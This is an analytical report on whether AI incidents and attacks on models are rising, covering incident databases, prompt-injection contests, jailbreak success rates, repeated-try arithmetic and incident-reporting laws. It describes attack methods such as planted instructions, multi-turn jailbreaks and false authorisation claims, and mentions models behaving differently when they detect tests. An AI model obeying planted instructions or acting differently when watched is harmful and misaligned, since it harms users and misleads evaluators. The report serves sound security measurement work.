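Reported flaws in AI products have also increased. Cisco Talos' *Patch, track, repeat* found 330 AI-related CVEs for 2025, up from 168 the year before. It searched for keywords including "Claude Code", which Anthropic first released in 2025, and "Model Context Protocol", which Anthropic introduced in late 2024. A search for today's products will naturally find fewer flaws in a year when some of them didn't exist. Garrity also lists 28 flaws in AI systems as newly exploited in real attacks in the first half of 2026, and describes this as an increase.

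Something similar could soon happen to records of model vulnerabilities. If researchers set thousands of agents to look for prompt injections, the number of reported injections will rise sharply, whether or not criminals are using them.

### Which rises are hard to explain away

If the chance of recording an incident rose by about half in a year, that would account for the AI Incident Database's growth even if the number of real incidents stayed the same. Such an increase is quite believable, because there is much more reporting on AI and the editors look for neglected cases. The number of incidents has probably risen, given how many people now use AI, but the database's count can't establish that.

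For changes in reporting and detection alone to explain the rise in AI-assisted hacking as a whole, the chance of a case being recorded would have had to more than double between 2025 and 2026. That is less likely, but new publishers and better detection could account for a good part of the rise. For attacks in which AI did some of the work, the chance would have had to increase sixfold in less than a year. Firms were already keenest to publish these cases, so this rise in misuse is the hardest to attribute to reporting.

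It still isn't a count of exploited model vulnerabilities, since some of those attackers had no safeguard to get past. The growth in software flaws is just as well supported, since two tallies agree on it to within 3%, but it mostly reflects better searching. The rise Netskope reported is probably real too, and the most likely reason is that companies have given their assistants access to more data that could leak.

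## Are models getting easier or harder to break per attempt?

Tests can show whether attacks are becoming less likely to work because, unlike incident counts, they include failed attempts. In most published comparisons, an attack is less likely to work on this year's model than on last year's. The leading developers' newer models usually resist planted instructions better than the models they replaced, sometimes several times better. Progress against other kinds of attack is less consistent, and an attacker can often make up for a lower success rate by trying more times.

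### What goes into a success rate

An attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. Testers decide what counts as an attempt and as a success, and their choices can change the rate severalfold.

In the prompt injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, contestants could try an attack in a chat and submit it for judging only if it seemed to work. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of the 271,588 chats but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. The researchers calculated the success rate per chat, which seems right because abandoned attacks also failed.

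Most attacks counted as successes only if they went unnoticed, which also lowers the figures. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the other criteria in roughly half of those, which gives its official rate of 8.5%. The 16% might matter more to a firm using an AI assistant, since sending money to a stranger can do harm even if someone notices.

Jailbreaks are harder to score because the scorer has to judge whether an answer is harmful. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with automated attacks based on 7,826 harmful requests. Three other models voted on every apparent success. Both Claude models resisted most of the attacks, but the study found that the overall figures understate their remaining weakness.

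People also disagree about individual cases. SecurityWeek reports that when a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Fable 5 passes some risky requests to an older model, which might have written the first group, but a useful answer would help a criminal whichever model wrote it.

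The attacker's skill can matter more than anything else. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives results from two versions of an automated attacker made by the security firm Gray Swan. Both versions had 200 tries at each of the same 40 coding scenarios, but Gray Swan trained the second for longer and on more varied attacks. The last column shows results with added "probes", which inspect what an agent has fetched before the model acts on it.

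| Model, with reasoning on | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Opus 5's rate rose 34-fold without any change to the model. Opus 5 looked much safer than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker but much less safe against the stronger one.

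Fable 5.1's score is odd for another reason. A classifier sends requests that look like hacking to the older Opus 4.8, which answered about 64% of the requests in the stronger attacker's test. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a success. So the 56.87% mostly measures an older model. (It doesn't follow that Fable 5.1 is immune, because the classifier may have taken away the most dangerous attacks and left it the feeble ones.)

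### The same attacks on old and new models

Comparing the overall rates from two different tests is therefore close to useless. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on an earlier public contest, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded over 62,000 times, or 3.4% of the time. The later contest had a similar rate, 3.2%, but it used different models and scenarios and usually required concealment as well.

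A fair comparison of two models runs the same attacks on both. Gray Swan does this by collecting successful attacks from its contests and running them on new models. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the July 2026 results, and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* (The Decoder) gives the figure for the previous Opus model. By September, Gray Swan's benchmark had 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios covering coding, tool use and operating a computer through its screen.

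Developers also run their own tests. OpenAI compared its models on a set of jailbreaks for hacking requests. Anthropic gave its models 61 coding requests that break its rules, ten times each, and 112 malicious tasks to carry out on a computer. It ran both tests without the extra safeguards it uses in its products.

| Test | Who ran it | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Contest attacks, rerun | Gray Swan | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 45% | Gemini 3 Pro: 16% |
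| Planted instructions, up to 15 tries, July 2026 | Gray Swan | Opus 4.8: 5.5% | Opus 5: 2.0% |
| Planted instructions, up to 15 tries, July 2026 | Gray Swan | GPT-5.5: 20.8% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 20.0% |
| Planted instructions, up to 15 tries, September 2026 | Gray Swan | Fable 5: 6.5% | Fable 5.1: 1.0% |
| Hacking jailbreaks, share not refused | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol: 41% | GPT-6 Astra: 8.5% |
| Malicious coding requests, share not refused | Anthropic | Mythos 5: 9.3% | Mythos 5.1: 9.7% |
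| Malicious computer tasks, share not refused | Anthropic | Mythos 5: 14.3% | Mythos 5.1: 14.3% |

The Gemini comparison is biased because Gemini 2.5 Pro took part in the contest and some of the 2,679 attacks were included because they had beaten it, while Gemini 3 Pro arrived later. But this bias can't explain the whole drop. Dziemian and colleagues took at most nine attacks per model from each of 41 scenarios, so at most 369 came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all of those had worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and none on Gemini 3 Pro, the remaining attacks would have worked 36% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and at most 19% on Gemini 3 Pro.

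Anthropic acknowledges the same problem, and its September card leaves out models that contestants had targeted. The cleanest comparison in the table is therefore between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and the change is large. On the same attacks, the best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Test conditions could explain part of the difference between Claude and other companies' models, since Claude ran with its standard blocking classifiers, while the other companies' public services may or may not have had extra safeguards.

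OpenAI's models barely improved at resisting planted instructions between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The two other versions of GPT-5.6, Terra (30.4%) and Luna (43.9%), were easier to hijack this way than GPT-5.5.

GPT-6 Astra's improvement on jailbreaks looks much larger, with almost five times fewer requests getting past its refusals. OpenAI says new training techniques also made it more robust over longer exchanges. OpenAI chose and scored the test, and a request the model doesn't refuse may still get a useless answer. Still, both models faced the same set of attacks, and a difference that large is unlikely to be noise.

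In the last two rows, Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding requests about as often as Mythos 5 did (the gap is two or three runs out of 610) and malicious computer tasks exactly as often. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it can't verify. The false stories described earlier exploited this weakness, so better resistance to planted instructions doesn't imply better resistance to a hacker who says he is a penetration tester.

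In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz sees "noticeable slippage" on some of Anthropic's harmlessness measures for the next version, released in November. Most scores are still very high, though, and he suspects that when the model loses points, the scoring rules are often wrong.

A developer could also get a low attack success rate by making a model refuse nearly everything, so these figures mean little without knowing how often the model helps honest users. Mythos 5.1 helped with 98.4% of the legitimate security requests in the coding test. In early use, Fable 5.2's classifiers blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1's, and Anthropic says they are just as robust, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

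### Hours of expert work

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures how long its experts need to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. They needed minutes for one model and several hours for another released six months later, a 40-fold increase according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, according to the UK government's summary.

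Expert time is a useful measure because testers aren't limited to a fixed list of attacks and can change their approach whenever a model blocks them, as a real attacker would. But the 40-fold figure compares two models and applies only to certain kinds of malicious request. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the institute's Xander Davies attributes the gain to targeted investment by companies, for example in separate classifiers, rather than to models becoming more capable. He also says robustness varies a lot between subjects, companies and types of access. A model that takes about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse may be much easier to jailbreak for something its developer worries about less, such as fraud.

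Anthropic's Fable 5 may be even harder to break. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reports that over 1,000 hours of testing, including a bug bounty, produced no universal jailbreak. These hours aren't comparable with the institute's, because they may be the combined work of many testers of varying skill.

The time it takes to find a jailbreak doesn't reflect how easily it can be reused. An expert who spends seven hours finding a universal jailbreak can use it again in a minute and pass it on to others. For anyone who has it, the model is as easy to break as it was before the developer's improvements, at least until the developer notices. Making jailbreaks slower to find therefore protects best against people who have to find their own, and helps less against the reuse that this report is about.

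### When an attacker keeps trying

Suppose each attempt has a chance p of succeeding and the attempts are independent. The chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

In the earlier example, ten tries at 10% each gave an attacker a 65% chance of getting through. If the developer cuts the success rate per try to 1% but the attacker makes 100 tries, the chance is still 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), because the tenfold increase in tries almost cancels the tenfold improvement in defence.

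A person typing into a chat window might need an afternoon to make 100 attempts, but with software they take very little effort. An attacker who plants instructions doesn't even have to try repeatedly on one target because, as Anthropic points out, they can send the same email to a thousand inboxes.

But the formula often overstates the danger because attempts are rarely independent. The table compares its predictions with measured results. The figures for Opus 4.6, an earlier Claude model, come from VentureBeat. For Opus 5, the rate per try is the average over all 40 coding scenarios, and the measured result is the share of scenarios in which at least one try worked.

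| Test | Rate per try | Tries | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, planted instructions | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, coding, earlier attacker | 2.68% | 200 | 99.6% | 67.5% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

The main reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Imagine 100 scenarios, 20 in which every attack works and 80 in which none does. The success rate would be 20% on the first try and still 20% after a thousand. Real scenarios are less extreme, but extra tries help the attacker more in some than in others, and in a few they may not help at all. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test, so a model's average can obscure the difference between easy and hard scenarios.

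The assumption that attempts are independent can also be wrong in the other direction. An attacker who learns from each refusal has a better chance on the tenth try than on the first, so the formula would understate the danger. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues studied, successes rose roughly in line with attempts for every model, with no sign that contestants were running out of ideas. For several models, successes rose faster between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, perhaps because someone found an effective strategy and reused it.

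Limiting the number of tries can therefore be as valuable as improving the model. If a provider suspends an account after ten suspicious requests, an attacker with a 1% chance per independent try has about a 10% chance of succeeding before the suspension, compared with 63% over 100 tries. The attacker can open another account, but that takes extra effort.

### Models that anyone can download

In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) tested eight open-weight models for Cisco, a networking and security company. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, so that anyone can download and run it. The researchers used both single prompts and "multi-turn" attacks, which continue over several messages. Multi-turn attacks succeeded from 25.86% of the time against Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to 92.78% against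 Mistral Large-2. These rates were two to ten times higher than the single-prompt rates.

That figure is much worse than the 1.0% for Fable 5.1, but the two are hardly comparable. Gray Swan measured whether planted instructions could hijack an agent, while Cisco also tested whether users could get forbidden answers by persisting through a conversation.

Cisco's study of hosted models is a much better comparison. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, with about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), these were the ranges:

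| Models | Single prompt | Multi-turn |
|---|---:|---:|
| 15 hosted models | 2.2% to 64.9% | 7.9% to 88.3% |
| 8 open-weight models | Not comparable as a range | 25.86% to 92.78% |

The best hosted model did much better than the best open-weight one, but the worst hosted model did nearly as badly as Mistral Large-2. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, open-weight models were also generally weaker, but attacks succeeded most often against Google's hosted Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a company that rents a hosted model doesn't automatically get a robust one.

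Conley and Chang also found that the hosted models ranked differently on single prompts than on multi-turn attacks. A buyer who chose the model with the best single-prompt score might not get the one that holds up best in a long conversation.

The robustness of open-weight and hosted models could easily diverge even if it started out equal. When a hosted model's developer learns of a new attack, it can add a classifier the same day, which protects every customer at once. A hospital running a copy it downloaded last year has to notice the problem itself, then install a newer model or add its own filter. Davies credits much of the recent progress to separate classifiers, which users of open-weight models have only if the developer publishes them, and which they must then choose to run.

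Open weights also give attackers an advantage, because they can download the same model that a company uses and practise on it for weeks without being monitored or banned. Attacks tuned to one model usually fail on others, as described earlier, but here the attacker can tune them to the exact model being targeted. Jailbreak rates therefore matter a good deal to an honest firm that puts an open-weight model in its helpdesk, though not to a criminal who runs a copy with its safeguards removed.

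### From the laboratory to the field

Some test conditions make models look easier to break than they would be in real use. Gray Swan's contestants knew more than real attackers usually do, and its automated attacker trained on the same scenarios it later attacked. Repeated failed attempts may also expose a real attacker. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks and warn against treating them as measures of security in real deployments.

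Other test conditions make models look harder to break than they are. A fixed set of attacks becomes an easier test as it ages, because developers can train against known attacks and attackers come up with new ones. This can happen quickly. Opus 5's failure rate within 15 tries on Gray Swan's benchmark rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September. By September, the benchmark had gained newer attacks, and Anthropic's report included 670 that the company had not used before. The September test also let Opus 5 hand some requests to an older model, but handovers made little difference for the other Claude models on this benchmark, so the newer attacks are the more likely cause of the increase.

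Opus 5 did far better than Opus 4.8 on the same attacks, but comparing Opus 4.8's 5.5% from July with Opus 5's 4.8% from September would have shown almost no progress. It is just as easy to overstate progress, because a developer that keeps using the same old test can report a lower rate every year while attackers succeed as often as ever.

Defences need testing against attackers who can adapt to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) did this with both human and automated attackers, in a contest that covered ten models and five defences. It found that stronger, adaptive attacks get past defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Gray Swan now repeats its own contest, with six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer three-week bounty on production agents, the complete products that customers use. Testing complete products should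 give a better idea of real weaknesses, because an attacker has to beat the filters and permission checks as well as the model.

Models may also behave differently when they detect a possible test. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 flagged possible tests more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model is more careful when it detects a possible test, its test scores will overstate its resistance to attack in real use. Nobody has shown how large this effect is for attack success rates. It could be small for planted instructions, because the model has to detect the attack before it can respond more carefully.

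Finally, a success rate counts every successful attack equally, however much damage it does. Suppose an assistant can only draft replies, 2% of attacks on it succeed, and each success costs the firm $100 to put right. The next version can also make payments. Only 0.5% of attacks on it succeed, but each success costs $5,000. The average loss per attack rises from $2 to $25, even though attacks succeed a quarter as often.

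## Is harm per use rising?

Harm per use has probably fallen for AI incidents as a whole, because use has grown much faster than most incident counts. Nobody has published the figures needed to tell whether the same is true of attacks on deployed models.

### Three quantities in one count

The number of incidents in a database is the product of three things:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × recording probability

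In the earlier example, the assistant had 10 million conversations, with 10 harmful events per million. Each event had a one-in-ten chance of becoming public, which gave 10 public cases.

Growth in recorded incidents is the product of growth in use, in harm per use, and in the probability that an incident is recorded. The AI Incident Database lists 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, an increase of 55%. If the probability of recording didn't change, harm per use fell only if use grew by more than 55%. If that probability halved, the true number of incidents grew 3.1-fold, and harm per use fell only if use grew by more than that.

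| Recording probability | Harm per use fell if use grew more than |
|---|---:|
| Rose by half | 1.04-fold |
| Stayed the same | 1.55-fold |
| Halved | 3.1-fold |
| Fell to a quarter | 6.2-fold |

Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the number of people in the US who use a chatbot each week rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. Their figures imply that the average for 2025 was about three times the average for 2024. If AI use in general also tripled, harm per use fell by about half, assuming harms were as likely to be recorded in 2025 as in 2024. If they were half as likely to be recorded, it instead rose by about 4%. So harm per use rose only if the likelihood of recording fell by roughly half or more. Such a drop would be surprising in a year when newspapers were paying more attention to AI harm, though editors do lose interest in repeated stories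 about the same scam.

This is a rough calculation, and the number of chatbot users is a poor measure of exposure for much of the database. Exposure to deepfake scams, for example, depends on how many fake videos people see, which has little to do with how many people use chatbots.

The average rate of harm across all uses can also fall while every kind of use gets more dangerous. Suppose that in one year people have 90 million chats, with 1 harmful event per million, and start 10 million agent runs, with 10 per million. The average is 1.9 per million. The next year they have 480 million chats and start 20 million agent runs, and both rates rise by a fifth, to 1.2 and 12 per million. The average still falls to 1.6 per million, because chats are safer than agent runs and their number grew faster.

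### One harm at a time

Mengesha and colleagues deal with this by having the analyst ask about a single harm. Their "monitoring question" specifies the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count, and the timeframe. It takes the form "Among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk event] per [timeframe]?"

The analyst then estimates both harm and exposure for two periods, using the best of four tiers of evidence:

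1. a direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as official crash reports
2. an estimate pieced together from partial sources
3. a plausible range from experts
4. no estimate at all, if the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

The two trends put the question into one of five classes.

| Class | Exposure | Harm per exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising or flat | Rising |
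| Mitigating | Rising | Falling or flat |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising or flat |
| Receding | Falling or flat | Falling |
| Unclassifiable | At least one trend is too uncertain to call | |

The term "Mitigating" can be slightly misleading because total harm may still be growing. US regulators recorded 537 crashes involving automated driving systems in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, while estimated mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million. The class is Mitigating because crashes per mile fell by about 42%.

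The self-harm case study mentioned earlier does not involve attackers, but it shows why the counting method matters. It concerns the number of conversations each year in which people in the US seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages them or fails to discourage them. Three ways of counting give very different growth rates.

| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
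|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6-fold |
| Cases those entries stand for | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | At least 5,000-fold |
| Estimated conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7-fold |

One of the two entries behind the jump in the second row covers OpenAI's statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. OpenAI could have published a similar statement a year earlier, which would have put the jump in 2024.

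The third row relies on two sets of figures from OpenAI. The company said that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applied to all chatbots in the US, this gives about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. OpenAI also published test results for successive models, from which Mengesha and colleagues estimate that about 60% of answers were bad until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Total harm therefore grew 1.7-fold while exposure tripled, and harm per conversation fell to a little over half its earlier level. (The paper prints this division upside down, as 3/1.7, but its answer of 0.55 is about right.)

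The method holds the estimate of harm per conversation constant before August 2025. The whole improvement comes from OpenAI's tests of GPT-5 and the assumption that rival chatbots improved at the same time. The tests used "challenging" conversations, so the totals are probably too high. Mengesha and colleagues allow for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates. With those margins, they give Mitigating a probability of 58.6% and Escalating 9.8%, and leave the rest as Unclassifiable. That seems a fair reflection of how much anyone knows, even for a harm on which a company has published unusually relevant data.

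### The same form, for planted instructions

Here is an illustrative security question in the same form. Of the sessions each calendar year in which a workplace AI assistant reads text from outside the company, in how many does a planted instruction get the assistant to reveal private data?

| Quantity | Who could measure it | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions that include outside text | The assistant's provider | Apparently none |
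| Planted instructions per session | The provider, if it can recognise them | Google's scan of web pages, which leaves out email |
| Share of planted instructions that work | The provider | Contests and automated tests |
| Successful thefts | Victims, if they notice | A minimum, from incident databases |
| Recording probability | Nobody directly | Apparently none |

Harm per session is the number of instructions attackers plant per session (second row) multiplied by the share that succeed (third row). Tests suggest that the success rate has fallen for some of the best models, but harm per session could still have risen. If the success rate halves while attackers plant three times as many instructions per session, harm per session rises by half. Because the second row is blank, the trend in harm per session is Unclassifiable.

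Mengesha and colleagues reached the same conclusion about data breaches from AI-enabled attacks on financial firms with at least 1,000 employees. Verizon's annual breach studies recorded 117 breaches at such firms in the year to October 2024 and 50 in the following year. But recorded breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300, and for about 70% of them the size of the firm was unknown. The organisations that send Verizon their data also change from year to year.

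No source separated the breaches by whether the attackers had used AI, so Mengesha and colleagues assumed that nearly all sophisticated attacks now involve it. They could not estimate the number of attacks because, they note, attackers don't declare their attempts and firms rarely report the ones that fail. This makes it harder for a bank to measure its exposure to attacks than for a car company to count miles driven.

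### Borrowing from epidemiology

Public health agencies have always had to work with late and incomplete case counts. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tried to apply the agencies' methods to the AI Incident Database. Their full procedure has four steps:

1. Estimate how long incidents take to reach the database, and add the recent ones that probably haven't arrived yet.
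2. Divide by a measure of use.
3. Remove the part of the count that rises and falls with media attention.
4. Sort the adjusted series into phases.

The six phases are modelled on the course of an epidemic. The first four are no evidenced occurrence, rare occurrence, rapid expansion, and "endemic and unmitigated", in which a harm has settled at a high level and nothing has reduced it. The last two are "endemic and mitigated" and "rare and mitigated".

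California's collision reports for self-driving cars provided a check on the results, because companies that test the cars on public roads must report every collision within ten days. The monthly counts in the AI Incident Database had a correlation of 0.12 with California's, where 1 would be a perfect match. The two records put a month in the same phase 15.3% of the time, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. This gives a kappa of 0.06, which means almost no agreement beyond chance.

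Some of this mismatch is unsurprising, since California counts minor collisions that newspapers would not report. The test was also harder on the database than on the full procedure, because the mileage data covered only four years and much of the sorting therefore used counts not adjusted for use. But most AI harms have no comparable data on use, so an analyst would usually face the same problem or a worse one.

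Abraham and colleagues had no official record of deepfakes to check against, so they used proxies. They measured exposure by the stars that programmers had given eight deepfake projects on GitHub, with less weight on older stars, and attention by Google searches for "deepfake". The adjusted series jumped in March 2022, about a year before the raw count rose sharply, and stayed high for the remaining 43 months.

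The jump persisted when the model's settings changed, which is some reassurance about the statistics but doesn't test the stand-ins, such as GitHub stars as a measure of use. Many people make deepfakes with commercial apps and never visit GitHub. If the apps spread faster than the stars accumulated, growth in use would appear in the model as growth in risk. The name of the phase was also a judgement call. The full set of rules gave "endemic and mitigated", but Abraham and colleagues changed "mitigated" to "unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any measure had reduced the risk at a structural level.

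They conclude that models of this kind are inadequate by themselves and that panels of experts should decide the phase, with the statistics as one input. This is sensible, but they haven't really tested it. In their demonstration, they picked out Waymo's and Cruise's main turning points in California from the incident reports, but they had already analysed the official collision data. The demonstration also found changes in how many cars were on the road rather than in how safe each car was.

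### The insurers' index

Deaths per mile driven is a simple measure of progress in road safety. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to build a similar measure for the most capable AI systems, using two indexes that both start at 1 in 2023.

The incident index averages four series: generative AI incidents in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and one series each for OpenAI and Anthropic, built from figures such as content reports and banned accounts. The usage index combines the number of Gemini and ChatGPT users, messages sent to ChatGPT, tokens processed, and companies' spending on model access, which has double weight.

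By 2025, the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.196, so there were about a fifth as many recorded incidents per unit of use as in 2023. A lower number is better. (A few passages call this the "usage-to-incidents" ratio, which is the wrong way round. That ratio would have risen fivefold.)

The number of recorded incidents per unit of exposure depends on both how much harm AI causes per use and how likely incidents are to be recorded. The index would fall to a fifth if AI became five times safer per use, or if incidents became a fifth as likely to be recorded. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing underreporting is the main bias in the AI Incident Database, which would make the improvement look too large. The company series probably err in the other direction, because a developer that gets better at catching misuse will ban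 more accounts, and nobody knows which error is bigger.

It also matters a great deal which measures are paired.

| Incidents | Use | Period | Ratio at the end (start = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---:|
| All four series | All five series | 2023 to 2025 | 19.6% |
| AI Incident Database | Companies' spending on models | 2023 to 2025 | 8.7% |
| Lawsuits | Companies' spending on models | 2023 to 2025 | 12.1% |
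| OpenAI's moderation figures | Messages to ChatGPT | 2024 to 2025 | 87.5% |

The second row shows the biggest improvement but is the least informative, because it relies on company spending on models. That spending was 25 times as high in 2025 as in 2023, but it doesn't include scammers who, for example, clone a grandson's voice.

The last row is the best match because both figures concern the same company's products. It shows a fall of only an eighth in one year, whereas the full index fell by an average of 56% a year. Even these two figures aren't fully comparable, because some of OpenAI's moderation figures cover only the EU while the messages are worldwide. The moderation figures also include harmful content that OpenAI caught in time.

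Trout and colleagues also recalculated the ratio leaving out one series at a time, and it still ended between 11.2% and 30.9%. When they left out two at a time, the ratio fell in 35 of 36 versions. The exception left only the two company series to measure incidents, and those have hardly any data for 2023. The result therefore doesn't depend on any single series, but these checks can't detect a fault that most of the series share. For instance, token use has multiplied partly because newer models reason at length before answering, and a longer answer to the same question doesn't obviously create more exposure to harm.

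Still, it is believable that the ratio fell. It could have risen only if use had grown less than 3.8-fold, and the number of weekly ChatGPT users grew about sixfold between January 2024 and December 2025. The size of the fall is less certain, and Trout and colleagues say that three yearly data points can't establish a statistically significant trend.

Their index also gives every incident the same weight, while they argue that the worst ones are getting worse. Their example from 2022 is an airline chatbot that made up a refund policy. By 2025, families were suing AI companies over deaths. So the loss per use, which is what an insurer would care about, could rise even as incidents per use fall. (The lead author works for a company that insures AI, so he has some interest in risks that are serious enough to need cover and tame enough to sell it.)

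The index is even weaker evidence about repeated exploitation. It mixes banned hackers with copyright lawsuits, so it could fall even as attacks on deployed models became more common.

### The case against calculating rates at all

Kumar and colleagues warn against using their registry to estimate failure rates. The registry draws on what people disclose, so its counts depend on who is publishing, and successful defences are rarely reported. Dividing these counts by use would give a number that looks precise but has no clear meaning.

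Mengesha and colleagues are more hopeful that the data can show trends, because a stable bias cancels out when years are compared. If a database catches 2% of incidents in both years, its growth rate is right even though its totals are far too low. The disagreement is about whether the bias is stable, and Kumar and colleagues have the stronger argument. They note that media attention, regulation, adoption and researchers' tools all change over time, and the self-harm case shows how much a single company statement can change a count.

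The two groups disagree less than they seem to. Mengesha and colleagues use incident databases mainly to set a minimum, which has little effect on most of their results. Their self-harm trend comes from a company's disclosures and estimates of use. The objection is much more serious for Trout and colleagues' index, because two of its four incident series are public records of the kind Kumar and colleagues distrust.

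### What companies will have to report

Mandatory reports could raise the recording probability and make it steadier. The EU, California and New York have all passed laws that require some.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems | Serious incidents | Most high-risk rules start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
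| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | Since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | Already applies |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents, as California defines them | From January 2027 |

According to Sidhu and colleagues, a serious incident in the EU is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under Article 73, companies have two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, 10 days to report a death, and 15 days to report any other serious incident.

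The EU's high-risk rules were due in August 2026, but the European Parliament (2026) voted in June to delay them. Rules for uses such as recruitment, credit and law enforcement now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts on 2 August 2028 (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The delay covers the rules that define a high-risk system, so Article 73 will probably produce few reports before those dates. It will also miss many systems already in use, because the rules cover these only if their makers significantly change the design after the relevant date.

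The timetable for the duties on general-purpose models has not changed, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission has been able to fine providers of those models since August 2026.

California's definition is narrower. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries that result from a stolen or altered model or from losing control of one. It also covers a model that deceives its developer, outside a test, in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York originally planned a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but switched to California's definition.

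These laws wouldn't cover most of the attacks in the earlier sections. The hacker who broke into nine Mexican agencies with Claude's help stole a huge amount of data, but he didn't steal a model or, as far as anyone knows, injure anybody. An email assistant that leaks a memo isn't on the EU's list of high-risk uses. The list does include CV-scoring assistants, but one undeserved recommendation is unlikely to count as a serious incident.

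The public also won't see much of what companies do report. Mengesha and colleagues found that EU reports go to different authorities, that nobody is required to combine or publish them, and that the two state laws don't require public disclosure either. A regulator might therefore know that the same trick had worked on six companies without a seventh company hearing about it.

Incident reports also count failures but not uses, so they can't give a rate of harm per use. California requires self-driving car companies to report their annual mileage as well as their collisions. For AI assistants, the equivalent of mileage would be the number of sessions or agent runs. When reporting becomes mandatory, counts will jump because of the law, so comparisons with earlier years will be useless for a while.

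### What aviation can and can't teach

People who want better AI incident reporting often point to aviation. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) studied nine safety-critical industries and found that the US aviation regulator alone runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for groups such as pilots, air traffic controllers and technicians. A controller may notice something the pilot missed. Similarly, in an AI incident, the user sees the bad answer, the operator sees the logs, and only the model's developer can tell whether other customers have the same problem.

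Wei and Heim also found that one reporting system rarely works both for learning from mistakes and for punishing them. A technician who expects a fine will keep quiet about a mistake. An AI company is likely to be just as reluctant to volunteer details of a successful attack to an agency that can sue it.

But voluntary reports don't give a failure rate even in aviation. NASA collects them from across the industry and merges duplicates, but Kumar and colleagues note that it warns against using them to estimate how often incidents happen or whether they are becoming more common. The number of reports depends on how willing people are to write them. An airline that starts encouraging crews to report near misses will look more dangerous in these reports, even though it may well be getting safer.

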